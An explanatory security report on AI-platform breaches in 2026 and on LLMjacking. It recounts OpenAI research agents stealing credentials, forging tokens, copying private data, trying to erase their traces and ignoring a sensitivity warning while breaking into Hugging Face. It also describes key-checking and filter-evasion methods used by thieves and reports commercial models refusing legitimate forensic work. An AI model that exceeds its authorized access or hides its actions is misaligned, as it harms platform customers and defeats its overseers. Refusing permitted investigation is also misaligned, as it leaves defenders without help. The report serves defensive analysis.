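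Another stolen key let the agents sign their own identity tokens. Services accepted these tokens because the signatures were valid. With one of them, an agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. Hatagale recommends keeping signing keys in a dedicated device or service that signs tokens without revealing the key. An intruder could still forge tokens while inside the system, but not after losing access.

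The agents also collected database credentials and read limited results from the database behind the dataset service. They searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about the test, according to *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September by Swarm traces, a group that analyzed traces the agents had left on public websites.

### An alert that woke nobody

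Hugging Face's monitoring system detected the attack. It collects signals from running programs and system logs, and language models separate the serious ones from the routine ones. ZenML reports that the system combined several signals into evidence of an attack but rated the alert too low to page the engineers on call. The alert came on a weekend, and the low rating delayed the response. Once involved, the security team shut down the vulnerable dataset software and cut internal network access.

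OpenAI had made a similar misjudgment two weeks earlier. On June 27 an alert led its staff to discover agents misusing the package service during an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Hugging Face had to sort through thousands of commands, many of them encoded, to find out what had happened. Its investigators first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between studying an attack and carrying one out. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company ZAI whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. GLM-5.2 helped them work out how the agents had encoded the stolen data and find a key the agents had left in their logs. The investigators then recovered about four times as many stolen secrets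 as in their first search and learned which credentials to replace.

Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), recommends having such a model tested and ready before an incident. The notice gives privacy as a second reason, since neither the stolen credentials nor the attack data left Hugging Face's systems. It does not criticize safeguards in general, and it is right not to, because a provider asked to explain a working attack cannot easily tell who is asking.

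Hugging Face still did not know who had attacked it. On July 20, while following up on an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its responsibility the next day.

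### What the agents reached

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym challenges and solutions. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset service. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

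A finding of "no evidence" depends on which records survive. Much of the timeline comes from logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the container on Modal while it was stopping the intrusion, and the 17,600 actions are only those it could recover. Swarm traces later decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had stored in chains of shortened web links. Hugging Face told the group that it already had this material but had not known about that list of links. The first total counts actions and the second counts pieces of code, so the larger number does not mean that Hugging Face missed most of the attack. The finding also shows that some of the stolen information stayed on public websites for more than two months.

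The links contained Hugging Face API keys, which no longer worked because the company had revoked them in July. The company cannot undo the disclosure of how its internal systems are arranged, and it asked the group to remove those details before publishing. The agents had also moved private data through public Hugging Face repositories, in at least one case after encrypting it. A stranger could have found some of this material, though none of these sources reports that anyone did.

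Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Hatagale partly supports this, reporting that the agents sent every potentially destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that tests whether a command would work without carrying it out. But they created pods, changed a repository and copied private files. Swarm traces found that they also tried to delete traces of their work and ignored a warning that the data was sensitive. The agents' narrow aim probably explains why customers lost so little. A criminal with the same access could have gone after private models.

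It is not settled whether anyone broke the law. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the internet and led to a conviction.

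### How the public account changed

Hugging Face wrote its first notice within days of the attack, and the later reports corrected and enlarged it:

| | Hugging Face, July 16 | Hugging Face, July 27 | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | AI agents of unknown origin | An agent using OpenAI models | Many agents, mostly using one unreleased research model |
| Way in | Two flaws that ran code | One flaw that exposed files, one that ran code | The same two flaws |
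| Credentials | "Several" | 136 keys in a single secret | Keys to clouds, databases, the private network, code and messaging |
| Customer data | Not yet known | Five datasets | Selected rows and archives, with no total |
| Source code | Published software clean | Write access, but nothing released | Four repositories downloaded, one changed but not merged |

The correction about how the intruder gained access matters to other platforms because a company that read only the first notice might have checked its dataset software for code execution and overlooked the file read, which supplied the first production credentials.

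Two differences remain. Hatagale reads the timeline as showing that the agents had administrator rights on two clusters, while OpenAI counts equivalent rights on one and a privileged pod in another. This may be partly a matter of definition. OpenAI also lists several private files and groups of rows without stating whether all of them belong to the five datasets. Both companies have reputations to protect, and each has evidence the other lacks. OpenAI has the agents' own records, and Hugging Face has the logs of the systems they entered.

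Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes do not mean the early reporting failed, as long as each correction is dated. That seems fair for a notice whose assessment was explicitly incomplete. Still, "several" was a poor description of the stolen credentials, and for eleven days customers had only that word to help them decide how urgently to replace their own keys.

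### Reports of earlier activity

On May 13 an agent in a training run used someone's leaked Hugging Face token to look for a file it needed. On May 26 other agents found six leaked tokens, created a repository and set up a small program in Spaces that relayed web requests for them. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026), published in September by the news site Auton AI News, dates the first probing to May 13. That date matches OpenAI's report, but the headline exaggerates what the agents did in May.

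These agents misused customers' accounts in May, which is unauthorized access, but OpenAI does not report that they entered Hugging Face's production systems then. OpenAI says the May activity came from an unrelated research project and that it has no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion. The agents in both incidents used leaked user tokens. If someone had noticed this in May and searched for other exposed tokens, the July agents might have had fewer to use.

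Cross also writes of at least 1,200 agents, while Swarm traces counts 700. The number is uncertain, partly because many agents ran briefly and worked from shared notes.

### Repairs

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset software, and the container on Modal went offline with the provider's cooperation. Other repairs, which ZenML lists, would limit an intruder who finds a new flaw:

- No pod can reach the metadata service any longer.
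- Each cluster has its own credentials, and the access tool no longer hands out a list of every cluster.
- The company replaced its credentials even for clusters the agents had not entered, and in some places switched to short-lived ones tied to a particular program.
- Serious alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

It also rebuilt the compromised core clusters from scratch. Cross puts this at about a third of Hugging Face's systems, a figure the company's notice does not give. Rebuilding is expensive, but an intruder who has controlled a machine may have left something behind. Writing for the training organization SANS, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident argues that rebuilding from copies known to be clean is safer than relying on an attack history that an AI model reconstructed and may have partly invented.

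### New attackers or familiar weaknesses

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, and describes the systems they defeated as "hardened." That description is hard to accept for the inside of Hugging Face's network, where one secret held 136 keys and one credential gave administrative access to several clusters. Elastic, which sells attack detection, calls the path through the platform familiar and says its existing rules check for most of that behavior. According to Hatagale's summary, Hugging Face similarly concluded that the individual weaknesses were ordinary.

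Ordinary defenses blocked some of the agents' attempts. The list of permitted addresses stopped their first attempt on the metadata service, the cluster did not give secrets to a node's identity, and the cloud provider's permissions blocked changes they tried to make. They succeeded where such a barrier was absent, as a human attacker would have.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, nevertheless maintains that basic security alone cannot stop autonomous agents. Its best evidence is that failed attempts did little to slow them. Only 56 of the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face logged took data out, and most of the rest achieved nothing. A person might give up after a few hundred failures or never try an unlikely combination of settings. Agents that share notes can test many combinations at once, so a company can no longer count on a minor mistake going unnoticed.

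Defenders also have less time to respond. An alert that waits from Saturday afternoon until Monday morning might still be useful against an intruder who needs weeks to explore a network, but these agents had control of machines in several clusters by the end of Sunday morning. However, thousands of failed attempts produce far more detectable activity than a patient intruder would, and Hugging Face's system did detect them.

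## The break-ins at Fireworks AI and other AI platforms, October 2026

In October 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks AI twice and reached datasets and model weights belonging to paying customers. Fireworks runs open-weight models for other companies and trains customized versions of them. Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Three of its customers, Uber, Cursor and Notion, have traced losses of their own to the thefts. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test, and customers lost little.

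### October 6: secrets stored for evaluation jobs

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which summarizes the company's first bulletin, says the intruder had used them to read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job runs a model on test examples and scores its answers. The scoring program may need a database password, or a key to another company's model that judges the answers, so customers store these secrets with the platform, which passes them to the job as environment variables.

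Fireworks' own credentials could expose customers' secrets because some internal identity must be able to read a secret to pass it to the job. If one identity can read many customers' secrets, stealing that identity's credential exposes them all. A platform can limit the damage by giving each job an identity that can fetch only that job's secrets, and only while the job runs. Fireworks later withdrew excessive privileges from its accounts, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Before that, some of its identities probably had more access than they needed.

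As David notes, Fireworks had not said by mid-November how the intruder obtained the internal credentials, so nobody outside the company can tell what would have prevented this first step.

### October 24: a way in through a supplier

Fireworks rented research and development machines from another cloud company, which criminals attacked on October 23. The next day, according to Greig, the intruder used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorized job, which exposed more customer data.

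A cloud company can usually use its control plane to start programs on the machines it rents out or change who may log in to them. Someone who takes over the control plane can therefore bypass many of the customer's precautions. SemiAnalysis had found poor isolation at several GPU clouds that summer, though nothing ties its findings to this supplier. However the intruder got in, the job could harm Fireworks' customers only because the development machines held or could access their data. Using invented data for development would have limited the loss to Fireworks' own work.

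Fireworks detected the second break-in the same day. 杨 reports that the company saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25.

It is unclear whether the same people were behind both incidents. Fireworks told Claims Journal's reporters, who work for Bloomberg, that evidence linked a criminal group to the early October incident, but it did not identify anyone for the later one. 杨 attributes the whole sequence to a single group that steals access to language models for resale. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) cautions that this attribution is Fireworks' own and that Bot Mutiny could not check it.

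### What the intruders reached

杨 gives the fullest list of the exposed data:

- descriptions of customers' resources, including their names, ID numbers and creation dates;
- addresses, invoices, account balances and records of credit use, but not card numbers, which Fireworks does not store;
- for a small number of customers, secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights.

A person familiar with the second break-in told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data.

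"Unfinished" weights could be weights saved before training ended, or an incomplete copy of a model's files. Training software usually saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not waste the whole run. A version saved near the end may work almost as well as the finished model, and a thief could continue the training. If the intruder copied only some of the files, the copy might be useless.

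Fireworks found no impact on its Inference product (which answers live requests), its Training SDK (a software library for training), or a product called Nexus. 杨 reports that all three operate by default under a policy of zero data retention. Under such a policy, the platform keeps a prompt and its answer only as long as it needs them to respond, so an intruder who searches the platform's storage the next day will not find them.

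An intruder who controls the machine can still read prompts during processing, so Fireworks' assurance about live requests also depends on its investigators being right that no intruder gained that control. Unit 42, which investigates break-ins as well as doing research, helped them.

The company's temporary restrictions fit this division between live and stored data. Fireworks switched off batch inference, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, and stopped customers from uploading and downloading training datasets themselves. Both features normally depend on stored files. The Training SDK stayed available, and Fireworks moved the training jobs of another product, Fireworks Lab, to an isolated environment with additional protection.

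### From the first notice to the second

In its first bulletin, on October 9, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. On November 9 it reported access to the billing records, datasets and weights, and described the second break-in, which had happened 16 days earlier.

The accounts of the November notice disagree about when the datasets and weights were exposed. Claims Journal and David connect the exposure to the first break-in, while 杨 describes the second as the cause of the wider loss of customer data. If Claims Journal and David are correct, the intruder had already reached datasets when Fireworks said it had no evidence of this. If 杨 is correct, the October bulletin may have been accurate when Fireworks published it.

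A customer who read only the first notice would have replaced stored keys, which is fairly quick, but would have had no reason to warn the people described in a dataset. By the time the second notice came out, a thief could have had the data for a month.

### Uber: storage built for a supplier

On October 7, an intruder used the provider's credentials to read Uber's data, according to the filing with Iowa's attorney general described in HotHardware's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026). The data included names, addresses, dates of birth, driver's license numbers and images of the licenses. Uber reported in its filings that 149,346 people were affected. As of November 13, the notices that Bot Mutiny cited covered only about 7,870 people in three states.

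Uber had created the cloud storage for the provider's work, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports that Uber confirmed the provider was Fireworks, although Uber's notice to the people affected does not name it.

Fireworks discovered the misuse on October 6 and began to contain it, but credentials that opened Uber's storage still worked the next day. Uber could have closed the storage, but Fireworks did not tell it about the misuse until October 9. Uber then cut its data connections with Fireworks and, while investigating, found on October 13 that the intruder had accessed personal information, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). A warning on October 6 to every customer that had given Fireworks access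 might have given Uber time to close the storage.

Uber attributes the theft to its provider, but Uber's own defenses also failed. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* notes that Uber's cloud security team managed the storage. Uber's monitoring raised no alert because the credentials were valid. If Uber had accepted them only from Fireworks' network addresses, it would have stopped a thief working from elsewhere, but not one working from inside Fireworks. An alarm for unusually large downloads might have caught either, unless Fireworks routinely read the images in bulk.

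One precaution did work, since the credentials did not give access to any other Uber systems. Uber had found no misuse of the data when it sent its notice, but identity thieves can use names and license images for years.

### Cursor: from old records to a malicious extension

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It had given Fireworks a key to a bucket of agent traces, which are records of what the agent read, wrote and did during a session. *An update on our recent security incident*, which Cursor published on November 13, says that Fireworks exposed the key and that an attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.

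The key gave read-only access, so the attacker could copy the traces but not alter them. The traces came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their sessions out of training. The exposure affected fewer than 0.05% of users. Cursor had removed credentials from the traces but missed a few. A coding agent opens configuration files and reads command output, so its traces can easily include passwords.

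Starting with the credentials in the traces, the attacker got into online services that Cursor's staff used. The services contained archived source code, support emails, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations and credentials that users had sent to the support team. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so the credentials that gave access to the first service had probably been valid for months. Short-lived credentials would have expired before the attacker found them.

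On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to put altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users. Anthropic had not published these copies. The source from which Cursor obtains extensions was clean, so comparing the copies on the server with the originals would have exposed the tampering.

The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The attacker meant it to open a back door for remote login. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, this step failed on most computers because the attacker's code had mistakes and the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension still sent details about the computer to the attacker and added the attacker's login key. Cursor at first identified one altered version and later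 two, and it did not connect the incident to Fireworks until November.

Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on November 1, and it blocked that attempt. It has since restricted the use of its suppliers' credentials to expected locations where possible, and it now scans its code and other internal data for secrets. Cursor accepts part of the blame, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate." That is a fair description, because the theft at Fireworks gave the attacker only the first key, and everything after that depended on credentials that Cursor or its users had left in records and support messages.

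### Notion: conversations kept for analysis

The workspace company Notion sent live requests to open-weight models on Fireworks. It also ran jobs there that sorted users' conversations with Notion AI into categories for Insights, a feature that showed customers how they were using AI. The stolen data included conversations for Insights. Notion (2026) says in its advisory that no other features were affected.

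Notion learned about the theft in stages. On the evening of November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to contain artificial test data. Notion had disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that customer data might be involved, and on November 8 Fireworks confirmed the final dataset. Because Notion had already deleted its data from the platform, it analyzed a copy that Fireworks supplied. Notion contacted affected customers on November 9.

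The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion calls most of the conversations "unattributable", meaning no label showed who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also did not include the results of the AI's tool calls, such as searches. But a conversation without labels is still not anonymous if its author mentions a name, a client or a project. Affected customers can view their conversations inside their own workspaces, so Notion could evidently match them to their owners. Notion advises customers to treat the conversations as exposed and to replace any password or key pasted into them.

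A conversation with Notion AI starts as a live request, which a platform can process without storing it. But to sort thousands of conversations by topic, someone has to collect them in a dataset and store it where the sorting job can read it. The security of that copy depends on the storage, however strict the policy on live requests is. Cursor made a similar distinction when it said that the exposed traces came from storage used for historical analysis and that live requests were safe.

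The insurer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it chooses a platform with zero data retention for its claims letters, then saves 5,000 of them, with the correct answers, to test each new version of the model. It needs the same letters to compare versions, so it can't delete them after each test, but it can remove names and medical details the test doesn't need and delete the set when the project ends. Keeping the letters in its own bucket would not be enough. Uber and Cursor did that, but they gave the platform credentials to their buckets, which a thief could also use.

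All three customers cut their data connections with Fireworks or moved their work elsewhere. Each company traces its loss to Fireworks, but as David points out, none has confirmed in its statements that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

### Twelve platforms in about a month

Fireworks was one of many companies to report a break-in that autumn. Read and McCarthy (2026), who both work for Wiz, listed nine platforms in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* on October 30 and had added three by November 3. Some of these platforms host models, while others host ordinary applications or sell tools to programmers. Customers trust all of them with keys to AI services.

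Eight of the twelve had given a cause or described the attacker:

| Platform | Date in Wiz's list | Way in, according to the platform | Attacker or purpose, according to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | October 6 | Stolen credentials | "Agent swarm"; criminals reselling model access |
| Andromeda | October 9 | None reported | Part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | October 14 | Stolen credentials | None reported |
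| Lightning AI | October 15 | Stolen credentials | None reported |
| OpenCode | October 16–17 | A "legacy system" | "Agent swarm"; distillation |
| Railway | October 20 | Extra privileges gained in its build systems | None reported |
| Warp | October 23 | An outside supplier | "Agent swarm" |
| CommandCode | October 28 | None reported | Distillation |

The other four were Northflank, Trigger.dev, Chainstack and Brev. Unauthorized activity on Brev, which NVIDIA owns, lasted from October 4 to October 20.

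Zeabur published a full account of its incident and then decided to close because of it. Developers give such a platform the keys to everything their applications use, so one break-in can destroy the trust its business depends on. The consequences were less severe for Fireworks. On November 10, the day after it published its second notice, Bloomberg's sources said the company was negotiating an investment at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion.

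Criminals used some of the stolen keys to run language models at the owners' expense. One person alleged on social media that thieves had also used keys stored at Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, but Read and McCarthy treat this claim as anecdotal.

### One campaign or several

The best evidence for a single campaign is that every public report described intruders searching for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. The incidents also occurred within a few weeks of each other, and Andromeda described its own as part of something larger.

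The methods of entry, however, suggest that different groups were responsible. Three platforms blamed stolen credentials, and others blamed an old system, a supplier or a flaw in how they built software. Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or shared dependency that linked the attacks. They suggest that a market for stolen model access makes such thefts easy to profit from, which would give unrelated groups the same reason to look for the same keys. Google's threat analysts, quoted by Greig, support this explanation. They describe diverse criminal groups in several regions, some of which break in and then hand the access to others to resell. Two platforms could therefore have had different intruders whose stolen keys ended up with the same seller.

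One break-in may also have led to another without anybody planning a campaign. The attack on Cursor started with a key from Fireworks, and Warp blames an outside supplier for its incident. Lightning AI had earlier suffered a supply-chain attack, in which criminals tamper with software that others install. Such an attack can give criminals credentials to use later, but nobody has shown that this happened here. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first announcements probably prompted other companies to search their logs. Brev's intrusion began before Fireworks discovered its own, but Wiz did not add it to the list until November 2.

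It is harder to establish whether AI agents carried out the attacks. Read and McCarthy call the series "agentic", but the reports of an "agent swarm" come from three of the companies attacked, and a company that has lost its customers' keys may prefer to describe its attacker as new and unusually powerful. Wiz observed that someone tested keys from one of the breached platforms within 30 minutes of the theft, checking keys from several organizations in about a minute. This shows that the thieves had automated their work, but an ordinary script can test keys that fast without AI.

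In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could confirm that its agents were responsible because it had their records. Most of the platforms attacked in October had published few technical details by early November, and their logs record only the attackers' side of each connection. A rapid series of varied attempts could come from AI agents or from skilled people using good tools. If the attackers used a commercial model, the company that runs it may have records that could establish whether AI agents carried out the attacks.

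## Stolen credentials used to run hosted models, 2024 to 2026

The criminals who took model keys from hosting platforms in October 2026 could sell them in a market that had developed over more than two years around LLMjacking, in which thieves run models on a victim's account. Intruders had long mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but this usually costs the victim money slowly, because a hijacked machine can do only so much work. A thief with a key to a hosted model uses the provider's machines instead and can run up a large bill in hours.

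### One web server, ten AI services

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), published by the security company Sysdig in May 2024, coined the term and described the first documented case. The attackers exploited a flaw, public since 2021, in a web application built on an outdated version of Laravel, a popular toolkit for websites. They stole cloud credentials and tried to use them to run Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers other companies' models through an API. The attackers were real, but the account was probably a decoy, because Sysdig had configured it to record as much as possible.

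The attackers' script could check credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Azure, Vertex AI and OpenRouter, without running any real prompts. On Bedrock, it sent a request bound to fail and read the error message. An error about the request's contents meant that the credential could run the model, while an access-denied error meant that it could not. AWS logs these errors, and Sysdig published a rule to detect them.

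The script also referred to a reverse proxy, a server that, like LiteLLM, adds a credential to each request and forwards it to the provider. A criminal can load one with stolen credentials and sell access to it without revealing the credentials to buyers. Brucato took the reference as a sign that the attackers wanted money.

Updating Laravel would have stopped the attack at the start. Even without the update, the stolen credentials would have been useless for LLMjacking if they had lacked permission to run Claude, which an ordinary website doesn't need.

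### How Sysdig reached $46,080 a day

Brucato estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Claude 2 then cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.024 per 1,000 tokens of answer, or $0.016 on average. Bedrock's starting quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, a geographic group of data centers, and Brucato assumed that the thief used four regions:

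- 500 × $0.016 = $8 a minute in one region
- $8 × 60 × 24 = $11,520 a day in one region
- $11,520 × 4 = $46,080 a day in four regions

This is a maximum, not a measured loss. To reach it, a thief would have to use the full quota in all four regions every minute of the day. The same calculation would give $69,120 if the thief's traffic consisted entirely of answers, and more still for a more expensive model. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) put the possible cost for Claude 3 Opus above $100,000 a day, also by calculation.

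The traffic came in bursts. Of the more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock that Sysdig recorded that summer, 61,000 came within three hours on July 11. The early estimates of daily charges were made before anyone had reported a bill that large, but they were about right. By 2026, Mandiant was seeing actual charges above $100,000 in a day.

### A key left on GitHub

Many victims publish a key by mistake. The security company Permiso reports in *When AI Gets Hijacked* that almost all the LLMjacking incidents it saw at its clients began with a key exposed on GitHub, the code-sharing site. None of those clients had recorded the thieves' prompts, so Permiso set up a decoy AWS account that recorded prompts to find out what the thieves wanted. It put the account's key on GitHub on June 25, 2024.

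Attackers tried the key within minutes. AWS's automatic checks also found it that day, and AWS emailed Permiso with advice. Permiso left the key active so that it could watch the attackers. On August 1 AWS applied its quarantine policy, which blocks a list of actions that thieves often attempt with exposed keys, but the list did not yet include running models on Bedrock. On August 5 one user's traffic rose sharply, and Permiso counted more than 75,000 successful calls in two days. AWS cut off the account's use of Bedrock about 35 hours after the rise began and about 42 days after the first misuse. Wiz records that AWS added Bedrock to the quarantine policy on October 2.

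An attentive owner would have revoked the key after the first email, ending the theft long before 42 days had passed. The 35 hours are more worrying, because that is how long a thief could run models at full speed before the provider stepped in.

Nearly all the recorded prompts came from a sexual role-playing service. Its operator used jailbreaks, instructions written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. A small share of the conversations involved the sexual exploitation of children. Permiso found circumstantial links to one public site but could not establish who ran the service.

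Sysdig also found that about 95% of the prompts it recorded were role-play. Others came from a student who wanted help with a university project and lived in Russia, where sanctions had blocked legal access. Some thieves check whether an account records prompts and avoid it if it does, so both samples miss the more careful thieves and may overrepresent role-players.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

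In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for Azure customers. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group had stolen keys from several customers and used them to run a business. A user typed a description into a program called de3u, which sent it to a reverse proxy. The proxy added a stolen key, forwarded the request to Azure and returned the image. De3u also reported when Microsoft's filters rejected a description, which helped users find wording that the filters missed. According to Microsoft, the group produced thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

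Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides its members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access at various prices, and users. It says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, though Microsoft acknowledges in its complaint that it does not know how the group obtained every key.

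The complaint rests on several laws:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to protected computers without authorization. Microsoft has to show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year and says that its investigation alone cost far more.
- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around a technical barrier that protects a copyrighted work. Microsoft argues that its Azure software is such a work and that its system of API keys is the barrier.
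- The Lanham Act protects trademarks, and the racketeering law known as RICO covers organizations that commit repeated crimes.
- Under Virginia law, Microsoft claims interference with its property and with its contracts.

Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the case to December 19, 2024. Microsoft did not yet know any of the ten defendants' names. A federal court in Virginia issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors.

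Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its legal actions through June 2026, still describes the outcome as a court-ordered seizure of the group's domains, which Microsoft says cut off the group's income. The list mentions no judgment, damages or arrests in this case, although it reports prison sentences in another. The allegations against the four named people have apparently not been tested at trial.

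### Unlimited access for $60 a month

The trade in stolen access continued after one group's website was seized. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), as summarized in Markovic's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), describes resellers who take over access from the groups that break in. Google calls their services "LLM Mixers" because they pool stolen access from many victims.

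One reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of supposedly the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes that only stolen keys could make this price profitable. A criminal who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call. That bill equals a month's fees from more than 16,000 subscribers, but the reseller doesn't need to earn anything close to that because the victim is charged for the calls.

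Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and revoked their keys. Resellers therefore need a steady supply of new keys, so a platform that stores thousands of customers' keys is an obvious target. Some criminals instead look for servers that need no key. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that honeypots run by Pillar Security, which are decoys made to look like exposed AI systems, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar attributes the attacks to a supply chain in which criminals find exposed systems, check that they work and sell access.

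The buyers include people who want cheap access and people whom a provider has banned or cannot legally serve. Read and McCarthy say demand also comes from distillation, which requires huge numbers of answers from the model being copied. Buyers also take a risk, because whoever runs the proxy can read what they send. The proxy in the Storm-2139 case logged users' prompts and saved their images.

### From a test call to 800,000 calls

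Wiz observed two companies' Bedrock keys after thieves took them from one of the platforms breached in the fall of 2026. These were real thefts. Both companies had previously used the keys heavily from that platform's machines. Read and McCarthy describe one case in detail:

| Time | Activity on the stolen key |
|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | One call from a home internet address. It asked for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, then for Claude Opus 5.5, which worked |
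| Following days | 14 to 120 calls a day |
| Four days after the first test | One call to each of many models, from dozens of addresses. All worked except Fable |
| A few hours later | A script listed the account's usage limits. Bulk traffic began 22 seconds afterward |
| Next 30 hours | About 800,000 calls, of which about 90% succeeded |

During the quiet days, the calls on the two companies' keys came about a minute apart and followed the same pattern. Wiz concludes that a single program was checking whether both keys still worked. Someone selling stolen keys might check them this way, although Wiz does not show that anybody sold these two.

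The calls averaged more than seven a second and stopped when someone disabled the key. Claude Opus models, which are among the more expensive, handled about three quarters of the successful calls. Wiz doesn't give the size of the bill.

Rate limits slow a thief less when they apply to each region separately, because the thief can spread calls over several regions. Suppose a provider accepts 100 calls a minute from an account in each region. If a thief sends 400 calls a minute to one region, the provider rejects 300 of them. If the thief spreads the same calls evenly over four regions, all of them go through. Brucato had multiplied the daily cost by four for the same reason.

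In the Wiz case, Bedrock spread the thief's calls across regions automatically. It can route a request to whichever region has spare capacity, which keeps a customer's service running when one region is busy. The stolen key's policy allowed worldwide routing, and the thief used it for every call. Only about 6% of the calls hit a rate limit. Restricting the key to the region and models its owner used would have subjected the thief to an ordinary regional limit. A limit on the account's total use across all regions would also have constrained the thief.

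The theft could also have been stopped in the four days between the first test and the surge in calls. The first test came from a home connection, although the key had previously been used only from a hosting platform's machines. Accepting calls only from the platform's addresses, the rule that might have helped Uber, would have made that test fail, but some platforms change addresses too often for this to be practical.

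### What a stolen key opens besides the model

Beyond the bill, the damage depends on what else the stolen credential permits. A key that could only run the insurer's claims-sorting model would not give a thief access to the storage bucket with last year's letters or to the model's weights file. The thief could learn about them only from the model's answers.

A key intended for running models can still expose stored data if the company has connected the model to other systems. Many companies, for example, let a model search internal documents before it answers. A thief whose key can query such a system can ask it about the documents.

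Logs carry a similar risk. Bedrock can save every prompt and answer to a bucket or log service that the customer chooses, and Brucato reproduces an entry containing the full text of both. If the insurer turned on this logging and the key gave access to the log bucket, the thief could read every letter recorded there.

Some keys also permit more than their owners may expect. Microsoft's complaint divides the Azure OpenAI Service into three groups of functions: the control plane, which creates resources and deploys models; functions for fine-tuning and uploaded files; and functions that run the models. According to the complaint, API keys work for requests that deal with content, which cover the second and third groups. A stolen key might therefore give access to files that a customer uploaded for fine-tuning. Microsoft's public accounts of Storm-2139 describe image generation and resale but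 do not mention theft of such files.

The greatest danger comes from general cloud credentials, which Mandiant found to be the most common way into the companies it helped. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that intruders copied private source code to search it for passwords, queried databases for more credentials, and used one service account's permission to create tokens for more powerful accounts. With those tokens, they took the contents of the stores where companies keep passwords and keys. For these victims, the model charges might be the first visible sign of a much larger break-in.

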